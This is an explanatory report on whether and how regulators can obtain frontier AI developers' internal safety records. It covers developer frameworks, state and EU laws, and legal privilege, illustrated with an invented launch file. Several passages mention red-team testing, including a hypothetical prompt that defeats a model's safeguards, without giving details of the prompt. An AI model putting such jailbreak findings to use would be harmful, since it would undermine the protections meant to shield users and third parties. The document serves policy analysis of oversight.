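# Regulators' access to AI developers' internal safety decisions, and whether protection from it should be limited by function

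## Safety records inside an AI developer and the ways they can be protected

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, judge how likely those abilities are to cause harm, and decide whether to go ahead. A safety record is any document or data that a developer produces in testing a model, judging its risks or deciding what to do about them. A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise or investigate the developer, including a state attorney general who opens an investigation.

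Developers publish a good deal about their testing, in a form they choose themselves. Most of the law on whether a regulator may also read the underlying logs, memos and minutes developed in older fields such as medicine and banking. Regulators' access became a pressing issue in 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that year over what the state's attorney general called a culture of putting growth before safety.

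### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI describes its procedure in unusual detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which commits the company to tracking three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create an unprecedented way to cause such harm.

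Testing starts with automated evaluations. Staff run them on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the score as a lower bound, since better tools may draw out more later. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies, tests by outside firms, and red-teaming, in which experts attack the model by hand. Staff record the results of the automated evaluations in a Capabilities Report. If a model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could occur, the defence against each kind of harm, the evidence that the defence works, and the risk that remains.

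Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others. It cannot block a launch. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also promises to document the group's decision and reasoning.

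Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, receive the decision and the internal criticism afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

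These procedures keep changing. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model leaves isolated research systems for use by employees, and another before outsiders get it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Under that approach, a developer would have a sizeable safety file well before anyone proposed a launch date.

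Some safety records also exist because of legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but in May it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The new document commits OpenAI to recording why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. A developer would have some difficulty claiming that such a record was private reflection.

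### A launch file of six records

Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and six weeks later a customer uses it to break into another company's network. The developer then has six records on file, which illustrate how safety records can differ.

| Record | What it contains | What kind of material it is |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | Every prompt, response and action from 4,000 automated trials, in 31 of which the model broke into a practice server | Fact |
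| Evaluation report | Staff conclude that the model probably falls short of the danger threshold, and note that two tests ended early | Fact and expert judgement |
| Red-team memo | A tester tells the company's lawyer about a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and asks what the company would owe if a customer found it | Fact, opinion and a request for legal advice |
| Safety committee minutes | Four members favour release; a fifth wants three weeks' delay to fix the flaw | Mostly argument |
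| Executive's decision note | The chief executive approves the planned date and orders extra monitoring | Decision and reasons |
| Post-incident review | Engineers reconstruct the break-in and criticise the original testing | Fact and self-criticism |

Lawyers use the term deliberative material for opinions, advice and argument that people exchange before a decision, as distinct from the facts and the decision itself. The committee minutes are nearly all deliberative, and the raw logs contain no deliberative material. The other records in the file are mixed, and they cause most of the difficulty. For example, the dangerous prompt in the red-team memo is a fact about the model, and would be even if the tester had written to an engineer. But the tester also asks what the company would owe, which is a request for legal advice. The memo is therefore a dual-purpose document, meaning a record made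 both for a protected purpose, such as legal advice, and for an ordinary business or regulatory one.

Unlike the other records, the post-incident review is partly optional. OpenAI's governance framework commits the company to investigating an incident's root cause, scope and impact, but to writing a retrospective only "if needed". Managers who expect a review to become the main evidence against them can order a less thorough one or none. For that reason, some US courts have recognised a self-critical analysis privilege, which covers an organisation's candid reviews of its own failings.

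### Who might want the file

A regulator would want the records to check whether the developer followed the law and kept its own promises. The minutes and the decision note matter a great deal for this because they may show whether the chief executive knew about the flaw. A legislature might want the same documents to write a better statute, or to read them aloud at a hearing. Litigants include the company whose network the customer broke into, whose lawyers would seek out the dissenting committee member first, and possibly a competitor interested in the testing methods. Outside evaluators want the logs and access to staff so that they can test the developer's conclusions. The public wants to know whether the model is safe, but some members of the public would copy the dangerous prompt and use it.

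A single rule of access would not work, because the risk of disclosure depends on who receives the records. Publishing the raw logs would help attackers, but giving them to a regulator with secure storage would not, at least not directly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers publish high-level summaries of how they use models internally and send the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends redacted audit reports for outsiders and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. It also recommends that auditors see governance records and interview staff, which in the invented case would give them access to the committee minutes. Several of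 Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have some stake in wider access, but that does not weaken the case for giving different audiences different levels of detail.

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting its public Risk Reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Nearly all of these concern harm from circulation, so they are much weaker when the reader is an official with a duty of secrecy, though agencies do leak and attackers do break into them. Anthropic follows the same logic with outside reviewers. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers get a version with only the redactions the company needs to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, and Anthropic says explicitly that it will not redact material merely because it is sensitive. The policy does not require outside review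 of every report, but Anthropic must commission one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes that level of capability as a very high bar.

One of Anthropic's exceptions lets the company withhold material from a reviewer if sharing it would endanger the legal right to treat it as confidential. Lawyers have a similar worry about waiver, the loss of a legal protection through sharing the protected record. In the invented case, if the developer gives the red-team memo to a regulator, the injured company's lawyers might then be able to demand it too. Selective waiver would let the developer share the memo with the regulator while keeping the protection against everyone else. Where selective waiver is unavailable, even a developer with nothing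 to hide from the regulator has a reason to refuse to share the memo.

Other reasons to refuse access apply mainly to readers with power over the developer. Charnock and colleagues concede that limiting publication to summaries cannot remove the risk that regulators will find a developer's practices concerning. They answer that discovery serves the developer's own interest, because it can then fix the problem before something worse happens. That argument is persuasive for a developer that had overlooked the problem, but less so for one that knew about it and expects a fine.

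Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer, by agreement, with access close to that of an employee. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded evaluations. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. He quotes the terms accepted by one of the four, Apollo Research, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The contract therefore gives more protection to what staff say than to what the data show. An evaluator can accept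 such terms or walk away, but a regulator with a legal power to demand records does not need the developer's agreement, which is why developers look to the law for protection.

### Four kinds of protection

People who argue about "protecting" safety records often mean quite different things by the word, and at least four need separating.

Immunity from disclosure is a right to withhold a record. A developer with this immunity can refuse to give an attorney general a red-team memo, and a court will uphold the refusal. A privilege is a legal rule that grants this immunity to a defined class of communications, such as those between lawyer and client. If the parties dispute whether a privilege covers a record, a judge may inspect the record privately to decide, which is called in camera review.

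Confidentiality is a recipient's duty not to pass a record on. For instance, a regulator can read an evaluation report but may not give it to a journalist or a rival developer.

A use restriction lets the regulator see a record but limits how the regulator may use it. An agency might be allowed to study the post-incident review and warn other developers about the flaw, but not to impose a fine based on what it read.

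Immunity from liability protects against legal consequences but does not keep records secret. The injured company could hold all six records and still lose its case if a statute shields developers who followed an approved testing standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower protection, a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing that applies only if auditors follow established practice. This would protect an auditor from a lawsuit without concealing the auditor's findings.

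A single record can have several of these protections at once. The post-incident review, for example, could be open to a regulator, closed to the press and unusable as the basis of a fine. In practice, one protection can also have nearly the same effect as another. If the committee minutes are the only proof that anyone warned the chief executive, a right to withhold them comes close to immunity from liability. Unlike the other three protections, immunity from disclosure leaves a regulator with little means of telling whether the developer was right to withhold a record, because the regulator cannot see it.

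The central question is whether a frontier developer should be immune from having to disclose any of the six records to regulators. Defenders of immunity can argue that people speak and write less candidly when they expect an investigator to read the result. They can also appeal to institutional autonomy, the claim that an institution must govern certain internal matters without outside interference to do its work. If either argument succeeds for some part of the file, a further question is whether the immunity should have a functional limit, which would protect a record only so far as the protection serves a stated task, whoever holds the record. Under such a limit, the dissenting member's argument for delay might stay private, while the test results on the same page of the minutes would go to the regulator.

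## The powers regulators have to obtain safety records

Regulators can obtain a developer's safety records through routine filings or compelled demands. A routine filing duty requires the developer to send certain documents on a schedule, or soon after an accident, without being asked. In a compelled demand, an official specifies the records and can go to court if the developer refuses. Most duties in the AI laws that US states have passed since 2025 are routine filing duties, and they mainly produce summaries. The power to demand the underlying documents is much older, and in the United States it comes largely from consumer protection law.

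### How a compelled demand works

In the hypothetical case, a customer used a developer's model to break into another company's network. An investigator who wants the six records in the developer's launch file first needs legal authority over the subject. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that publicly promises to test its models and then skips the tests may have deceived its customers, so the FTC can plausibly investigate its testing. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

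The investigator then serves a written demand. The FTC often uses a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers or testimony. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it, and a commissioner must sign it under a resolution of the full Commission. In November 2023 the Commission passed such a resolution, lasting ten years, for investigations of AI products and services. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports, which it uses to study whole industries and to enforce the law. A state attorney general usually serves a subpoena, and California's attorney general can do so before filing a lawsuit.

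The developer can then object. FTC rules require the developer's lawyers to meet agency staff, normally within 14 days, and they can narrow the request or agree on dates at the meeting. If they fail to agree, the developer has until 20 days after service or the deadline for producing the records, whichever comes first, to ask the Commission to limit or cancel the demand, though staff can extend that period. A developer that withholds a record as privileged must list it and explain why, so the FTC would learn that the red-team memo existed, who wrote it and roughly what it was about, even without reading it.

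If the developer still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later demanded detailed reports to check that they had obeyed. The companies refused, and the government sued. The Supreme Court sided with the government and held that a court should enforce an agency's demand on three conditions:

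- the inquiry is within the agency's authority;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The agency does not need evidence that the company broke the law. The Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law. But it accepted that an agency could exceed its powers by making a sweeping demand unrelated to the matter under inquiry.

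A demand for a launch file would easily meet these conditions. A demand for everything a developer has ever written about safety might be too broad, but a demand for the committee's minutes on one model, after an incident involving that model, would almost certainly be allowed. The developer could also object that complying would be too burdensome, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) a federal appeals court expected a company making that argument to show that compliance would seriously hinder its normal operations. That would be hard to show for six records.

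State courts apply broadly similar tests. California's Supreme Court adopted the *Morton Salt* conditions for state investigators in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). New York's highest court, in *Myerson v. Lentini Brothers* (1973), also asked for some factual basis for the investigation. The break-in would presumably provide that basis.

None of these tests depends on whether disclosure would make the developer's staff less frank in future. A developer that wants to withhold its committee minutes on that ground must find a privilege that covers them, or persuade a court or legislature to create one. Without a privilege, it would probably have to disclose the minutes, which is why the argument over immunity from disclosure matters so much.

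A developer usually faces serious penalties only after it disobeys a court order, when the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow daily. Special reports are an exception, because the statute sets a daily penalty for failing to file one. In *Morton Salt*, the government sought $100 a day. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But a developer that objects in good faith risks little if it loses, and the dispute can take months. In that time, it could release another model relying on the same disputed safety process.

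Documents that the FTC obtains through compulsory process are exempt from freedom of information requests, although the agency can share them with other law enforcement bodies that promise to keep them confidential. The exemption gives a developer some protection from competitors and journalists, but none from the FTC.

### What developers must file under state AI laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments,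 the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

California also requires developers to report confidentially on models they use internally, which the public may not know exist. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. But the Act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, inspect the developer's premises or order an audit. An official who finds a summary suspiciously brief would have to rely on the attorney general's general powers to learn more.

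The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the bill to require annual outside audits, but the enacted law does not include this requirement. The audits would have started in 2030, partly to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

New York's law followed California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that both require as identical. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original New York bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. The final version removed that direct access and instead sends reports to a new specialist supervisory office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

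The new office may be able to regain some of what was lost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amendments, which take effect in January 2027, give the department broad authority to make and enforce rules. Nobody yet knows whether the department will use that authority to ask for more than summaries.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its duties resemble the other two states', apart from the audit:

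| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also receives incident and audit reports |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets |
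| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the attorney general brings the case for penalties. The Illinois amounts come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*. These penalties are modest for companies with revenue above $500 million.

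The incident reports are also narrow. All three laws define a critical safety incident as one of a few events, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. In the invented case, the customer directed the attack, nobody was hurt and the damage fell well short of $1 billion, so the developer would probably not have to report the break-in to any of the three states. Even when an incident qualifies, the states' reporting systems require only the date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what occurred, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to include its engineers' review of what went wrong.

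### Audits in Illinois and California

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor from 2028 and give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site, take no copies and keep it confidential. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings.

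The auditor has to judge whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which must cover how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to release a model. The auditor would struggle to check that a real review took place without reading the committee's minutes or at least interviewing its members. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. In the invented case, the overruled committee member would be an obvious person to interview.

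The state gets much less information than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the Act still allows the developer to redact what they see. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

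Illinois exempts full audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the agency or the attorney general from its Freedom of Information Act, but it does not make them privileged. The state's AI law does not require developers to send those papers, so the exemption would matter mainly if the state obtained them by subpoena or a developer volunteered them. Nothing in the audit provisions would let a developer refuse such a subpoena simply because the record came from an audit.

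California took a more cautious approach in two laws that its governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI risks. An approved organisation must report each year on its methods, funding and governance. It does not have to send the state any developer's records, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under one of the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. SB 813 therefore does not treat the audit as a secret, and a developer might well want to show it to the court.

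From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with California law to register with the state. The auditor's report must cover whether the client followed its own safety standards and where the auditor lacked access to evidence. These facts would be valuable to a regulator, but the auditor gives the report to the client and has no duty to send it to the state. Auditors must keep the report and supporting documents for ten years. If someone accuses an auditor of misconduct, the agency can obtain information reasonably necessary to investigate, which might include part of the audit file.

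An earlier version of AB 1405, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from revealing a client's confidential information, except in response to subpoenas and regulators' official inquiries. Legislators dropped that clause. The signed law contains neither a general duty of confidentiality nor a privilege, so auditors' duties to keep secrets will depend on their contracts and, for accountants, on their professional code. A private contract does not normally excuse an auditor from complying with a valid subpoena.

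### How filing duties strengthen a compelled demand

The state AI laws also help regulators obtain records beyond the filings they require. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework. Before SB 53, an attorney general who wanted a safety committee's minutes might have had to argue that a broken safety promise had misled consumers. California's attorney general can now argue that the minutes may show whether the developer followed the review process in its framework, which makes it easier to satisfy the *Morton Salt* conditions on authority and relevance.

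The rules on false statements have a similar effect. All three states prohibit materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that relies on this exemption puts its state of mind at issue. If it told the public that its safeguards were strong, the memo and the minutes would be among the best evidence of whether its managers believed that.

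The California and New York laws also preserve existing powers, because both state that the duties they impose add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that an attorney general may now ask only for quarterly summaries.

An investigator still needs some idea of what to ask for, which employees can provide. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish safety staff, or silence them by contract, for telling the attorney general about a violation of the Act or about what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The dissenting committee member could use this protection to reveal that the minutes exist and what they contain. Whether the flaw was dangerous enough to qualify would be open to dispute, because the Act's threshold for catastrophe is high.

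### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has stronger powers over developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission request the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The article has no exception for deliberative material, though EU rules on legal privilege may protect some legal advice.

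Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can itself evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Article 93 then allows the Commission to require corrective measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

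Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses these requests or gives incomplete or misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine itself after hearing the developer, which must then ask the EU's Court of Justice to overturn it. In the United States, a developer can usually wait for a court order before it faces any penalty, so the European procedure puts more pressure on a company to answer the first request. The Commission has had these fining powers only since August 2026, and how much pressure they add will depend on how readily it uses them.

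Article 78 requires officials to keep what they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A developer could object that a request asks for more than is strictly necessary, but could not refuse merely because a record was sensitive.

The EU also has a detailed routine filing, under the safety and security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. By the time a signatory releases one of the most capable models in the EU, it must normally give the AI Office a Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. It can send an interim version first and the full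 report up to 15 business days later.

The Model Report discloses more of the internal reasoning behind a release decision than anything the American states require. The developer must explain in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks. It must also include any reports by independent evaluators, which Article 78 then covers. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can supply this information on request.

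A developer's own staff write its Model Report, knowing that a regulator will read it. The invented developer could truthfully state that its safety committee had reviewed the evidence and favoured release, without mentioning the member who wanted a three-week delay. If the AI Office suspected the report was incomplete, it could request the minutes under Article 91, provided it needed them to assess compliance.

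After a serious incident, signatories must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a root-cause analysis later. The Code's definition of a serious incident covers some serious cybersecurity breaches and serious damage to property, so the break-in might count in Europe, though it probably wouldn't in California, New York or Illinois.

### Access to a model and access to the reasoning about it

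Some governments also examine models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under agreements with developers. Government testers can measure a model's capabilities without relying on the developer's claims. In the invented case, they might have found the prompt that defeats the safeguards.

But they would not have learned from the model that an employee had already reported the prompt, or that the chief executive went ahead after hearing a request for delay. Those facts determine whether the developer made an honest mistake or ignored a warning, and officials can get them only from people or records inside the company. An official who reads the minutes without testing the model may learn that everyone was confident, but not whether they were right. The US executive order of June 2026 likewise deals with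 government access to models rather than to a developer's reasons for releasing them.

The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, comes closer to internal decisions. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it gives regulators no new right to an auditor's findings.

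### Which of the six records these powers reach

If the hypothetical developer is large enough for the state laws to apply and has signed the EU Code, its routine filings would give regulators the substance of its evaluation report, an account of its reasons for release and, in Europe, a sample of its test logs. No routine duty would require it to hand over any part of the red-team memo or the safety committee's minutes. The developer might have to disclose the flaw that the memo describes, but not the tester's warning to the company's lawyer. An Illinois auditor may see more, but the auditor is not a regulator, and the state receives only a redacted report.

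A right to refuse compelled demands would most affect access to the memo and the minutes, because regulators have no other legal way to make the developer hand them over.

| Record | Routine filings to US states | Routine filings under the EU Code | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Compelled demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs | None | Samples from each relevant evaluation | If necessary for the audit | Yes |
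| Evaluation report | Published summary | Results and analysis in the Model Report | Yes | Yes |
| Red-team memo | **None** | **None** | Unclear where it seeks legal advice | Yes, except any privileged part |
| Safety committee minutes | **None** | **None** | If necessary for the audit | Yes, except any privileged part |
| Executive's decision note | None | Reasons for release and how the developer decided | If necessary for the audit | Yes, except any privileged part |
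| Post-incident review | None for this break-in | Root-cause analysis, if the incident is serious enough | If necessary for the audit | Yes, except any privileged part |

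## Legal privilege and trade secrecy as grounds for withholding

A developer that receives a valid demand for its launch file can withhold whatever a privilege covers. In the United States, two protections for legal work matter most. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Developers can also claim that a record contains trade secrets. That is a good reason not to publish the record, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator.

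### Communications with lawyers and the facts behind them

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how attorney-client privilege applies to a company under government investigation. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent its foreign managers a questionnaire about such payments, and he and outside lawyers interviewed those managers and about 33 other employees. The company voluntarily reported some of the payments. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

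An appeals court had ruled that the privilege covered only senior people with the power to act on a lawyer's advice. Its judges feared that a broader rule would create a "zone of silence" and encourage executives to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs and can themselves get the company into serious legal trouble. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, a junior tester at a frontier AI developer can write to the company's lawyer in confidence.

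The privilege covers only the communication with a lawyer. The IRS could not read what Upjohn's managers had told the lawyers, but it could ask the managers about the payments, and it had already interviewed about 25 employees. In the invented case, an investigator could ask the tester whether any prompt defeated the safeguards, and the tester could not refuse merely because the answer also appeared in a memo to a lawyer.

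This limit does not mean that a privileged document loses its protection because it contains facts, though some litigants have read it that way. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. If the whole red-team memo is privileged, the investigator has to get the dangerous prompt from the tester, the test logs or some other source. That is much harder if the investigator has never heard of the flaw and so does not know what to ask.

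The Court also held that the work-product doctrine applies to IRS demands. An opponent can sometimes obtain factual work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. The Court decided that this showing was not enough to obtain notes that revealed how Upjohn's lawyers had assessed what employees told them.

### Commissioning a safety test through a lawyer

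Red-teaming produces a long paper trail, and a record of a flaw can later prove that the developer knew about it. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, explain how a company can bring some of this testing under privilege. They write as practising lawyers advising companies, and their method has several steps:

- The company hires an outside law firm, which in turn hires and directs the testers.
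- The engagement letter states that the work will help the firm give legal advice about the model.
- The testers connect their findings to particular legal risks, such as reproducing copyrighted text or discriminating against job applicants.
- The lawyers document how they relied on the findings.
- Only employees who need the findings to deal with those legal risks may read them.

Ordinary safety testing continues separately, preferably with a different team or vendor. This two-track approach is modeled on the retailer Target's response to a data breach. Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under its outside lawyers, and in the litigation over the breach, the court held that the lawyers' investigation was privileged.

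Eichen and colleagues think courts would probably protect a red-team report produced in this way, although no court had ruled directly on the question when they wrote, during the Biden administration. Most courts ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, but some follow the *Kellogg Brown and Root* test, which requires only that legal advice was one of the significant purposes.

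The privilege claim is weak for the tests that frontier developers rely on most. OpenAI's staff run automated evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a danger threshold, and the company would need that information even if it employed no lawyers. California, New York and Illinois require these developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a developer could argue that its tests now have a legal purpose. But if the law requires a company to assess risks and publish a summary, the assessment starts to look like routine regulatory work, which a lawyer's involvement does not make privileged.

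Keeping a test privileged also conflicts with using its results. Eichen and colleagues warn that sharing even a summary with a regulator can waive protection for the underlying findings and related documents, unless the developer can rely on selective waiver. They consider it safest to disclose nothing from the privileged testing, or as little as possible. A large developer cannot follow that advice for the risk assessments that state law requires it to summarise publicly.

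They also recommend that as few people as possible inside the company read the report. But the engineers who would have to fix a flaw need to know about it, as do the people deciding whether to release the model. A developer that followed the advice strictly could protect the report but leave the flaw unfixed. It could send the engineers a separate technical account, but that account would probably not be privileged.

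### The Capital One breach report

Capital One, an American bank, tried to protect a technical investigation by arranging it through lawyers. In July 2019 the bank discovered that an intruder had accessed its customers' data. Its outside law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate the breach. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank claimed that it was work product.

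In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce the report. The law firm Willkie (2020) lists four factors that weighed against protection:

- The bank had a long-standing relationship with Mandiant.
- The law firm's agreement covered the same services as the bank's existing contract.
- The bank had classified Mandiant's retainer as a "business-critical" expense rather than a legal one.
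- The report mattered for business and regulatory purposes, as its wide distribution showed.

Readers of the cybersecurity firm's incident response report included regulators, external auditors and many employees outside the legal department, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

The district judge upheld the order in June. The bank needed to show that Mandiant would not have written a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation. It argued that its lawyers had changed the nature and purpose of Mandiant's work, and cited its own separate internal report as evidence. The National Law Review reports that the judge disagreed. According to MLex's *Capital One must turn over forensic data breach report, judge rules* (2020), one of his reasons was that the bank had a business-critical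 need for information about a breach and had already contracted Mandiant to provide it.

The Target and Capital One cases suggest that the lawyers' investigation is protected only if it does something the company would not otherwise have done, so having two reports is not enough. In the invented case, the developer's engineers reconstruct the break-in to prevent another. The developer may well expect a lawsuit from the injured company, but it would need much the same review without one. Having a law firm commission the review would therefore probably not protect the review from disclosure, especially if the developer had promised in its safety framework to investigate incidents. A separate memo by the lawyers on what the developer might owe would still have a strong claim to protection.

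### When lawyers advise changing the research

Lawyers sometimes advise on what researchers should study or write, and courts disagree about whether that advice is privileged. The most prominent dispute arose after the District of Columbia sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the District's consumer protection law in 2023. Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, then demanded them back because they described advice from its lawyers.

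In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled on the four documents in October 2025, after the judge read them in private. Two relayed advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the material. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted advice about researchers' planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

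The District argued that Meta had waived its privilege, partly because a senior executive had publicly denied that the company suppressed unwelcome research. The judge rejected this because the executive had not revealed any legal advice or made the statement to gain an advantage in litigation. On that reasoning, a frontier developer can tell the public that it takes every warning seriously without waiving privilege over what its lawyers said about a particular warning.

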